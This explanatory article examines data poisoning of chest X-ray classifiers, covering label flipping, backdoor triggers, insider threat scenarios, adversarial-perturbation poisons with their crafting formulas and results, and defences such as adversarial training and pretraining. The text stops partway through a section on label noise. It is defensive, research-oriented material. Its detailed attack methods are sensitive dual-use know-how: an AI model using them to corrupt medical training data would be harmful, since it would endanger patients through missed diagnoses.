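# Poisoning of chest X-ray classifiers and whether explanation methods detect it

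## What is a chest X-ray classifier, and what does it mean to poison one?

A chest X-ray classifier is a computer program that estimates from a chest X-ray how likely it is that one or more diseases are present. Developers use machine learning to train the program on thousands of X-rays labelled, for example, "pneumonia" or "normal". An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Data poisoning means altering those images or labels so that the trained program performs worse or behaves as an attacker wants. Some developers also produce heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that contributed most to the output and might show signs of tampering.

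Hospitals have begun to use these programs, though more slowly than people expected. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a program that sorted X-rays by urgency cut the average wait for a report from 11.2 days to 2.7. Newer systems add a language model and draft whole reports, but poisoning is still easiest to understand in a plain classifier, which is usually a convolutional neural network.

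### From pixels to a probability

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters, which are much smaller grids, often three by three, of numbers called weights that training can change. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, then moves along and repeats. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 0 over a patch of uniform brightness, and 3 × (200 − 20) = 540 over a boundary where the brightness jumps from 20 on the left to 200 on the right. The grid of sums therefore maps dark-to-bright edges, such as the border of a rib.

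Each layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to the maps they produce. Early layers respond to edges and texture, while later ones respond to larger shapes because each of their values depends on a wider area of the original image. The network learns these patterns during training. The final layers reduce everything to a score z for each disease, and the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts that score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a score of 2.2 gives p = 0.9. A classifier for fourteen diseases has fourteen such outputs, since one patient can have several diseases at once. People read p as a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that nine in ten films with an output of 0.9 show the disease.

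*Development of a chest X-ray machine learning convolutional neural network model* (Lee, 2024) describes a small classifier that Stephen Lee, a physician at the University of Saskatchewan, trained on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. The classifier outputs a single number, the probability that an X-ray is abnormal, and labels the X-ray abnormal if that probability is above 0.5.

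### Training, and starting from someone else's network

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a yes-or-no output the usual choice is cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label, 1 for abnormal and 0 for normal. An abnormal film with an output of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. If someone changes its label to 0 without altering the film, the same output has a loss of 2.30.

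The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Each training step computes the gradient over a small batch of images (32 in Lee's case) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − η × slope. The learning rate η sets the size of the move, and Lee started it at 0.001 and reduced it during training. These steps repeat, batch by batch, through the whole training set many times.

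Each of these slopes depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the score z, which for cross-entropy is p − y. For the film above, this is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training raises the score slightly. With the false label, it is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so training lowers the score, with nine times the force. The algorithm cannot distinguish a false label from a difficult case. Poisoning works because the examples whose labels differ most from the network's current outputs have the most influence on its weights.

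Few medical groups train a network from scratch. Most use transfer learning, in which they take a network already trained on another task and train it further, or train new layers on top of it, with their own images. Lee started from ResNet50, a fifty-layer network trained on everyday photographs. It classified 37% of the test X-rays correctly with only an untrained output layer added, and 79% with Lee's added layers and training. The whole project used 2,509 images, far fewer than the 112,120 in ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

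Reusing an existing network and training it on a small set of images also helps an attacker. The reused network brings with it whatever its makers, or anyone who tampered with their data, put into it. The small set means the attacker has to alter few images to reach a given poisoned share, which is the fraction of the training data that the attacker has changed. In a set of 2,509 images, altering 25 gives a poisoned share of about 1%.

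### What the performance figures mean for patients

Lee tested the classifier on 464 films not used in training. It classified 79% of all the films correctly (its accuracy) and flagged 69% of the abnormal films (its recall). Of the films it flagged, 96% were abnormal (its precision). Lee doesn't give the counts behind these rates, but all three are consistent with 291 abnormal films, of which the model flagged 200 and missed 91, and 173 normal films, of which it cleared 165 and wrongly flagged 8.

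The 91 missed abnormal films are the dangerous errors. If nobody else looked, almost one in three people with an abnormal film would go home with a normal result. Precision is as high as 96% largely because 63% of the films in the test set are abnormal. In a clinic where one film in ten is abnormal, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce 69 catches, 31 misses and about 42 false alarms for every 1,000 patients, which is a precision of about 62%. Recall does not depend on how common disease is in this way, so it is the more useful measure when the concern is missed disease.

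The fourth measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that the model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Lee's model has an AUC of 0.90 but a recall of only 69%, because many of the abnormal films it missed scored below the 0.5 cut-off but still above most of the normal ones. To catch some of these, Lee increased the contrast of films that scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and ran them through the model again. Recall rose to 74%, with 16 more abnormal films found for one more false alarm, and the AUC barely changed.

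An attack could also lower every score without changing the order of the scores. Recall would fall but the AUC would stay at 0.90, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not notice.

Bad data had already spoiled an early version of this classifier, with no attacker involved. Its accuracy was stuck near 50%, and when Lee checked the images by hand, he found errors in the NIH dataset. Lee switched to a smaller version that five board-certified radiologists had read. The labels in ChestX-ray14 came from software that picked keywords out of radiology reports, and Matsuo and colleagues note that later work found enough noise in them to impair models. If an attacker falsified labels in such a collection, they could be mistaken for the errors its users already expect.

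### Evasion and three kinds of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, separates attacks on a finished model from attacks on its training. An evasion attack alters an image given to the finished model. The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation to one patient's X-ray. This is a small change, usually hard to see, that is computed to raise the model's error. The model's weights don't change, so the next patient's X-ray gets the normal output.

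Poisoning happens earlier, and its effects last longer because it changes the model's weights. It can affect any later patient, long after the attacker has gone. It is also expensive to undo. In *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, Behrends's report from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo points out that a hospital cannot remove the bad data from a trained model, so it has to retrain the model from scratch and validate it again.

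*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies poisoning both by what the attacker alters (labels, images or both) and by the attacker's goal. The three terms in the table below overlap because they mix these two schemes. Label flipping is a method, while the other two are goals, so an attacker can flip labels to mount an availability attack.

| Kind of poisoning | What the attacker changes | What a test on clean images shows |
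|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | Images, labels or both, with the aim of lowering accuracy in general | A fall in accuracy, recall, precision or AUC, usually a large one |
| Label flipping | Labels only | A general fall if there are many random flips; little change if the flips concentrate on a small group |
| Backdoor | Some images, by adding a trigger, and usually their labels too | Close to normal performance |

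An availability attack is the easiest kind of poisoning to catch. Vassilev and colleagues say that monitoring the standard performance measures will usually reveal one, because the damage is large. This assumes that someone checks those measures before the model is used on patients.

Label flipping is the simplest kind of poisoning to carry out. For a normal-or-abnormal classifier, the attacker replaces the label y with 1 − y and leaves the X-ray untouched, so inspecting the pixels won't reveal the attack. If the attacker flips labels at random, ruining the model may require flipping a large share of them. Flipping labels only for a narrow group of patients is harder to detect because it can have little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose flipped labels caused Lee's classifier to miss ten more of the 291 abnormal films, all from one kind of patient. Accuracy would fall from 78.7% to 76.5%.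 Without any attack, Lee saw a similar drop, to 76.7%, after replacing ResNet50 with the deeper ResNet152.

A backdoor makes the model give a chosen answer when an image contains a particular mark or pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. In BadNets, the first published attack of this kind, from 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some of the training images and relabeled those images as a class they had chosen. The network learned to associate the patch with that class but stayed accurate on images without it. Zhao and colleagues include this accuracy on clean images in their definition of a backdoor. If none of Lee's 464 test films contained the trigger, a backdoored version of the classifier could score much the same 79%, 69% and 96% as a clean one.

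To use a backdoor, an attacker normally needs access to the training data and, later, to a patient's X-ray to add the trigger. A trigger that occurs naturally would remove the second step. Lee describes how a similar association could arise without an attacker. If one hospital sent more abnormal films than others, a model could learn to treat that hospital's watermark as a sign of disease. Lee ran a heatmap method on the classifier partly to rule out such shortcuts. A backdoor differs from a shortcut in that an attacker put it there, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

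The right-hand column of the table also depends on the test images having correct labels. Performance on the training images can't replace a correctly labelled test. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with zero training error and then failed on new images. A test set split off from a poisoned collection is little better, because it contains the same false labels and a model scores higher by reproducing them. The clean test has to use films that someone trustworthy has read independently.

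### Who could alter the data, and why they might

People who already have access to training data can poison a classifier without breaking into any system. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) treat insiders as the main threat. These include radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators, whose ordinary jobs let them add or change training records. In one of the paper's scenarios, an insider adds 250 to 300 altered images to a hospital archive that is regularly used to retrain a pneumonia detector. In another, a single hospital corrupts a model that 20 to 50 institutions train together. Privacy rules help the attacker in this second scenario because they prevent the institutions from inspecting one another's data.

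An attacker can also poison a classifier through outside suppliers. Lee downloaded the training images from Kaggle, a public site for sharing datasets, as many researchers do. In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand warn that data collected or curated by a third party may contain inaccuracies, whether accidental or malicious, and that these can carry over from a model trained on the data to any model built on it. A contractor who labels images for a hospital is one such third party, and is particularly well placed to flip labels. The vendor of a pretrained network is another, and its product may go to many hospitals.

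The proposed motives are conjecture. Abtahi and colleagues suggest harm to a particular group of patients, sabotage of an institution, an advantage over a rival health system, ideology and personal gain. They also imagine an insurer biasing a triage system in order to pay fewer claims. Cuocolo suggests extortion, which seems the most plausible motive because criminals already extort hospitals with ransomware. An attacker could corrupt a small percentage of a hospital's files instead of encrypting them all, leaving staff unable to tell which were genuine. A classifier retrained on those files would learn from the corrupted ones, whether or not the attacker cared about the classifier.

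### Has it happened?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone poisoning a medical imaging model in clinical use. Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios are threat models, not documented incidents. Farhad Abtahi answered no when asked whether such attacks are now happening in health care, in an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026). The real incident in Behrends's report, the 2021 attack that shut down the Irish health service's computers, was ransomware.

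The lack of reported poisoning cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. In Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, says that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments, but that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000. Chen was speaking of cyberattacks in general, most of which are obvious to the victim, as a backdoor would not be. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, based on their own judgement, that a poisoned health-care model would usually go undetected for 6 to 12 months. They ask regulators to create a system for reporting suspected manipulation.

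## How do adversarial images damage a model that trains on them?

Training changes a network's weights to lower its loss. An adversarial perturbation changes an image's pixels to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. Researchers first studied these perturbations as evasion attacks on trained models. In 2021 a group found that they can also poison training data. A new network trained only on perturbed images can do worse than guessing, even though every label is correct and the changes are hard to see. If a tenth of the images are clean, most of the damage disappears.

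### Computing a perturbation

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those pixels, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. This gradient has one slope per pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Every pixel then moves by ε, the perturbation bound, in the direction that raises the loss.

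A classifier with two input pixels and no hidden layers illustrates this. Its weights are 2 and −1, the image is (0.5, 0.4), and the true label is 1. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.65. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is the probability minus the label, or about −0.35. Multiplying this by the weights gives slopes of about −0.71 for the first pixel and 0.35 for the second, so the loss rises if the first pixel gets darker and the second gets brighter. With ε = 0.1, each pixel changes by 0.1 and the image becomes (0.4, 0.5). The score drops to 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3, the probability drops to 0.57, and the loss rises from 0.44 to 0.55.

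This attack is weak, since the model still gives the right answer. But the score fell by ε × (2 + 1), which is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, and that sum grows with every pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 of them. Suppose each weight has a size of 0.001 and ε is 8/255, so that each pixel changes by at most eight grey levels, or about 3% of its range. The score then falls by 50,176 × 0.001 × 8/255, which is about 1.57. A score of 0.6 becomes −0.97, and the probability falls from 0.65 to 0.27.

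Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in the score grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. In this example it is about 0.007, which is 224 times smaller than the adversarial change.

A deep network is not a simple weighted sum. For very small changes to the image it behaves roughly like one, and the gradient supplies the weights, but the approximation gets worse as the image moves. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

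xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to the edge of the permitted range. (The method is called "descent" even when it is used to increase the loss, as it is here.) Extra steps make a large difference on a deep network, but they would gain nothing in the two-pixel example because the slopes there never change sign.

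### A training set made of altered images

Ruining a model through its training data is a harder problem than fooling a finished one, because the attacker wants to raise the loss of a network that doesn't exist yet. Written out, the goal is to choose perturbations δ that solve

max E[L(F(x; θ(δ)), y)], where θ(δ) = argmin Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights θ that minimise the loss on the altered images. The left-hand part is the attacker's aim, a high expected loss when the network F, with those weights, receives clean images. Working out how a small change in the perturbations affects the outcome requires following it through a whole training run, which is impractical for a deep network.

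Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, avoided the problem. They trained one network on clean images and froze its weights. They then altered every training image with 250 steps of projected gradient descent against this "crafting model", and kept each image's original label. Finally, they trained new networks from random weights on the altered images.

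Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network in Lee's X-ray classifier, reached 94.56% accuracy when trained on clean images. When trained on the poisoned ones, with ε at 8/255, it reached 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. When they instead added random noise with the same bound, accuracy was 90.52%, so merely disturbing the pixels explains very little of the drop.

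Better-optimised poisons did more damage. Accuracy was 76.35% after training on poisons from the one-step fast gradient sign method and 16.53% after training on poisons from 50 steps of projected gradient descent. With the perturbation bound halved to 4/255, accuracy was 40.14%.

The attacker doesn't need to know which network the victim will use. Poisoned images made using a ResNet-18 cut the accuracy of DenseNet-121, which chest X-ray researchers often use, from 94.90% to 7.16%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses of these perturbations, that a perturbation computed on one model often fools another trained independently. They trace this weakness to faint image statistics that trained networks use but people ignore, and the weakness has persisted through a decade of new architectures.

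On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the same attack was weaker and reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. A class-targeted version, which pushes every image of one class towards the same wrong class, cut accuracy to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues argue that the ordinary attack moves images into relatively few classes, so the added patterns carry little information about the label and a network can ignore them.

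*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later reported about as large a loss of accuracy from this poison. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.21% with the poison, against 94.45% with clean data. The poisoned figure is close to chance, whereas the original result was below chance.

### Features of the wrong class

In the 2021 experiments, the poisoned network correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images but only 6.16% of their unaltered originals, because it had learned features that the originals lack.

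Fowl and colleagues argue that the network had learned features of the wrong class. For example, an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog until the crafting model classifies it as "cat". The photograph still looks like a dog to a person and is still labelled "dog", but it now contains some of the faint patterns by which networks recognise cats. A new network that trains on many such photographs learns to associate these patterns with "dog". It then classifies a clean photograph of a cat as "dog", because the same patterns occur there naturally. This would also explain an accuracy below 10%, since the learned associations steer the network away from the right class.

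A small change to each training image can reverse which class a feature indicates. For example, if a faint texture averages 0.52 in abnormal X-rays and 0.48 in normal ones, an attacker who can shift it by 0.03 towards the opposite class can change those averages to 0.49 and 0.51. A model trained on these films learns to associate low values with disease, although in clean films high values indicate disease. The same shift would only change averages of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.67 and 0.33, leaving their order intact. The poison can therefore reverse only faint features, and the harm depends on how much networks rely on them.

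The group checked several predictions of the wrong-class account. One was that a victim network's mistakes would follow the attacker's choices. As predicted, new networks trained on class-targeted poisons confused exactly the pairs of classes that the attack had linked on the crafting model.

Correcting the labels should also make the poisoned images useful again. The group kept the perturbed images and replaced each label with the crafting model's own prediction, so that a dog perturbed towards "cat" now counted as a cat. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the new label was the model's full list of probabilities, and to 78.98% when it was only the model's top answer. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because only the labels changed. Relabelling isn't a practical defence, because the victim would need the crafting model, and training one requires the clean data.

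Most of the recovery came from the perturbed images themselves rather than from the crafting model's predictions. When the researchers labelled photographs of house numbers with the crafting model's CIFAR-10 predictions and trained a new network on them, its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images was 30.19%. This is well above guessing but far below the 75.69% reached by training on the perturbed images. In another test, they removed every photograph of a cat from the relabelled data, so the only images labelled "cat" showed something else, perturbed towards "cat". A network trained on this data could still classify clean photographs of cats.

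Zhu and colleagues offer an account that also covers other poisons. They compared a network's features for clean images with its features for the poisoned versions, and estimated the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. Poisons that reduced accuracy more also tended to reduce mutual information more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This seems closer to a measurement of the damage than an explanation of it, since a network that has learned the wrong features will represent the two versions differently. It doesn't conflict with the wrong-class account.

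The 2021 poison lowered a two-layer network's accuracy only from 56.15% to 55.78%, but it lowered a DenseNet-121's from 94.91% to 11.80%. The researchers had crafted the poison on a ResNet-18. A two-layer network probably can't compute the features that a ResNet-18 uses, so it can't learn to associate them with the wrong labels.

### How much of the data must the attacker control?

All the collapses described so far required the attacker to alter every image. Fowl and colleagues also mixed clean and poisoned images in different proportions, and compared a network trained on each mixture with one trained on only its clean images. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

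| Share of images left clean | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, clean and poisoned | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

When half the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, the network's accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% when it trained on the clean half alone. Poisoning those images therefore did about as much harm as deleting them would have done. At the smallest poisoned share, including the poisoned images gave slightly better accuracy than leaving them out. Accuracy fell from 85.34% with 90% of the images poisoned to 6.25% with all of them poisoned.

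It is less certain why a few clean images help so much. A plausible reason is that they contradict the false association the model learns from perturbed images. Perturbed dogs carry cat patterns under the label "dog", while clean dogs carry dog patterns under the same label. Only the animal's visible shape agrees with the label in both, so training favours the shape.

These results suggest that an insider who added a few hundred images perturbed in this way to an archive of many thousands of clean films would barely affect a classifier's overall accuracy. An attacker who controls the whole collection, such as the operator of a download site, could ruin the classifier, but a single test on trustworthy films would expose the damage.

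However, clean images protect their own class and may do little for others. In a face-recognition test in the 2021 paper, the researchers altered the photographs of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others alone. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%, although they made up less than half a per cent of the people in the collection, because the attacker had altered every training photograph of them. A hospital that supplies every training X-ray of a rare disease would be in the same position as the attacker. If the classifier then failed to recognise that disease, its overall accuracy would hardly change. The attack may not work as well on X-rays as on faces.

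The dilution result also applies to one family of poisons, in which the attacker makes small changes to existing images. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds new images and knows both the training data and the victim's model. The victim kept a pretrained network frozen and trained only a final layer. Adding poison equal to 3% of the training set lowered accuracy by 29.54 percentage points when the final layer was trained on the same dataset as the pretrained network, and by 39.35 points when it was trained on a new dataset, which is the usual arrangement in medicine. But the added images looked like meaningless patterns, and anyone who opened them would have noticed. When the researchers required the images to look normal, accuracy fell by only 2.50 and 4.40 points.

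A loss of 4.40 points from a 3% addition is more than Fowl's perturbations caused at small shares, and it could matter on a disease classifier. Perturbation methods also differ in how quickly they lose their effect as they cover fewer images. *SoK* (2026), a study of methods that keep data out of models, compares several that add one fixed pattern to all images of a class. One worked only when it covered enough of ImageNet, while another kept more of its effect at low coverage.

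### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, despite its name, is a defence. It also trains a network on adversarial images under their correct labels, which sounds just like the poisoning above, yet it produces a model that resists perturbations. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave its standard form in 2017:

min over θ of Σ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

In adversarial training, the developer runs projected gradient descent against the network's current weights to perturb each small batch of images, takes one training step on that batch, and then computes new perturbations for the next batch. The new perturbations target any faint feature that the network has started to rely on, so the network has to use features too large for a change of ε to reverse. A poisoner computes the perturbations once, against a different network. Because they stay fixed, the victim's network can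 fit them as if they were ordinary features of the image.

Adversarial training works against poison because it trains a network to give the same answer everywhere within ε of its training images. If the attacker moved each pixel by at most ε, the clean image lies within ε of the poisoned one, so a network that succeeds at this will classify the clean image correctly too. In the 2021 experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy on class-targeted poisons to 83.01%. The other defences tested did far worse; blurring the images, for example, gave 11.94%.

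Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with several bounds and added a newer poison of their own, which forces the features of each class into a tight cluster. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, with a bound of 8/255 for both poisons.

| Bound used in adversarial training | Clean training data | 2021 poison | 2026 poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.45% | 11.21% | 9.95% |
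| 2/255 | 91.95% | 22.48% | 17.39% |
| 4/255 | 89.77% | 88.14% | 31.79% |
| 6/255 | 87.54% | 85.48% | 45.55% |
| 8/255 | 85.10% | 82.70% | 70.56% |

Adversarial training with a bound of 4/255 was enough against the 2021 poison, even though the poison itself had used 8/255. Against the newer poison, even a bound of 8/255 recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The clean-data column shows that adversarial training at 8/255 lowers accuracy by more than nine points when there is no poison. The drop can be far larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 that falls from 76.13% to 47.91%. In a hospital, lower accuracy would mean more missed diagnoses every day, even if nobody ever poisoned the data. Adversarial training also takes much more computation, because every training step includes an attack.

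### Does pretraining protect a model?

The victim models in the 2021 work were trained from random weights, but medical classifiers seldom are. Several groups have since studied whether a pretrained network is harder to poison. Most of this work concerns "unlearnable examples", which are availability poisons that people add to their own photographs so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Many of these poisons are made by reversing the sign of the step in projected gradient descent, so that the perturbation lowers the loss instead of raising it. The network can then predict the label from the perturbation without learning much about what the picture shows.

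Pretraining weakens most adversarial poisons. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six existing poisons on CIFAR-10, with every image altered. A ResNet-18 that started from random weights reached between 10.67% and 41.34% accuracy, depending on the poison. One that started from ImageNet weights reached between 23.17% and 82.72%, compared with 84.10% when trained on clean data. A pretrained DenseNet-121 reached at least 61% under all six. When they replaced the pretrained layers one after another with randomly initialized ones, accuracy fell steadily. A pretrained network already has features that describe the content of a photograph, so it can quickly connect content to labels, and the planted patterns lose their advantage.

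The early pretrained layers provide most of the protection, but only if the developer freezes them. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, divided a ResNet-18 into four blocks and froze different pairs. With one poison, accuracy was 13.91% after training from scratch, 79.27% with the first two pretrained blocks frozen, and 12.41% with the last two frozen. They found that early pretrained layers respond mainly to the broad, smooth structure of natural images, while these poisons put relatively more of their energy into fine detail, so frozen early layers pass on very little of the poison. If those layers are not frozen, they adapt to the poison during training.

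When Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026, *FUSE*) filtered the fine detail out of poisoned images before training, several well-known poisons lost much of their effect, which supports this explanation. But the 2021 poison may be more resistant to filtering, since blurring barely helped against it. Neither Li's group nor Wang's tested it, so its effect on a pretrained network remains uncertain. Its perturbations consist of features that a network learned from real photographs, and pretrained layers might let more of them through.

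Attackers can adapt their poisons to pretrained models, as Li and colleagues did. For each class, they search for a perturbation strong enough to make a pretrained network assign that class to images from other classes, then add it to the images that belong to the class. The perturbation then predicts the label more reliably than the image content does. This poison cut the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18 to 14.40% and of the pretrained DenseNet-121 to 20.32%. Wang and colleagues instead shaped their perturbations to resemble natural image structure, so that frozen early layers would pass them on. Their poison reduced accuracy to 32.96% with ImageNet weights and frozen early layers, compared with 46.88% to 66.77% for the seven older poisons.

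The adapted poison still loses most of its effect when some of the training images are clean. With Li's method, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached 14.40% accuracy when every image was altered but 71.88% when 90% were, which is better than the 67.57% from training on the clean 10% alone. When only 10% were altered, accuracy was 83.06%, almost the same as without the poison.

An attacker benefits from knowing the victim's starting weights. When Wang and colleagues computed older-style poisons against one set of ImageNet weights, a victim that started from those weights scored 28%, while victims with other starting weights scored 45% or higher. They conclude that attackers can't rely on this advantage, because in reality an attacker never knows the victim's weights. That conclusion is too optimistic for medical imaging, where many developers download the same few public networks and name them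 in their papers.

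## How much has poisoning harmed chest X-ray and other medical models?

The measured harm to medical imaging models ranges from almost none to complete failure. False labels on 2% of the training films lowered one chest X-ray classifier's AUC by about 0.1 and had no effect on others. When researchers altered every training image, some medical models fell below chance, though chest X-ray models were harmed less than most. Few of these researchers were studying attacks, and most were studying labelling mistakes or ways to stop companies from training on shared scans, but a false label or an altered pixel affects a network in the same way whatever the motive.

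### False labels on chest X-rays

Gündel and Maier (2019), in *Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise*, trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise tuberculosis, starting from ImageNet weights. They used 800 chest X-rays from two public collections, about half of them showing the disease. They flipped the same share of labels in both classes of the training set of about 560 X-rays, and tested each model on about 160 X-rays with their original labels.

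| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.775 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, the chance that the model ranks a random healthy film above a random diseased one rises from 7.6% to 19.1%. The drop in AUC with 10% flipped could be random variation, because an AUC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.02 with so few test films.

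Random flips do limited damage for a mathematical reason. Suppose a film has a true probability p of showing disease, and someone flips a share r of all labels at random. The probability that its label reads "diseased" is then

p' = (1 − 2r)p + r

When the fraction r of flipped labels is below 0.5, the probability p' that a film is labelled "diseased" still rises with the probability p that it shows disease. A network with unlimited training data would therefore rank films in the same order as one trained on correct labels, and its AUC would not change. However, the contrast between the classes shrinks. At r = 0.3, a film that certainly shows disease is labelled "diseased" with probability 0.7, and a healthy film with probability 0.3. With only a few hundred films, this weaker pattern is harder to learn, and the network can memorise the false labels instead.

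The AUC of 0.775 at 50% looks too high. With half the labels in each class flipped, a label carries no information about its film, so the AUC should be about 0.5. The result is probably higher because Gündel and Maier left the labels of a further 80 or so films correct and used those films to choose the best version of each model. An attacker who poisoned a whole collection would corrupt those labels too, so the real harm could be greater than the table indicates.

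When a fresh random 40% of labels was flipped on every pass through the data, the AUC was 0.905, against 0.791 when the same 40% stayed false throughout. With fresh flips, each film still has the right label most of the time. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from repeating the same false label for the same film, as a poisoned dataset does.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, used far more films and found a much less regular pattern. They trained a DenseNet-121 from random weights to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using 15,783 films from two South Korean hospitals. A radiologist had checked each film's label against a CT scan. They repeated the experiment with equally large samples from the NIH collection and from CheXpert, a Stanford collection labeled by software from written reports.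 The table gives the change in AUC relative to training with no added label flips.

| Labels flipped | Korean hospitals | NIH | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.080 | +0.012 | +0.005 |
| 2% | −0.097 | +0.020 | −0.003 |
| 4% | −0.107 | +0.041 | −0.005 |
| 8% | −0.118 | −0.031 | −0.048 |
| 16% | −0.197 | −0.014 | −0.022 |
| 32% | −0.176 | −0.111 | −0.028 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that networks are very sensitive to false labels, and that those trained on the public NIH and CheXpert collections only seem robust because the collections already contain so many. When a radiologist reread 200 films from each collection, the readings matched the existing labels 65% to 68% of the time for NIH and 77% to 81% for CheXpert. Random flips add less error when many labels are already wrong, which supports their explanation. If 30% of labels are wrong, flipping 2% of all labels at random corrects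 some of the wrong ones, and the error rate rises only to 30.8%. In a clean collection, the same flips raise it from 0 to 2%. The NIH and CheXpert test films also had unreliable labels, which would hide part of any loss in performance.

It is still hard to believe that randomly flipping 2% of labels lowered AUC by 0.1 in a collection this large, when flipping 10% lowered it by only 0.03 for Gündel and Maier, who used a fraction of the X-rays. Jang and colleagues appear to have trained one model per condition, for just 20 passes through the data, and they acknowledge that the experiment needs repeating. The NIH result at 4%, where AUC rose by 0.041, gives a rough idea of how much a single run can vary. Their significance tests don't resolve the doubt, since they report P = 0.86 for a CheXpert loss of 0.048 and P < 0.001 for a smaller loss of 0.028. The flips probably did lower AUC on the Korean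 data, but it is uncertain by how much.

*Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, a 2024 scoping review, nevertheless cites the 2% result as evidence of harm. Most of the studies it covers found that false labels did substantial damage, especially with small datasets, although a few found deep networks resilient.

### Random mistakes and chosen ones

All of these label flips were random, but an attacker can choose more effective ones. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared random errors with plausible ones on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes. To make plausible errors, they trained a model on correctly labelled images and gave each chosen training image a wrong label to which this model assigned a high probability.

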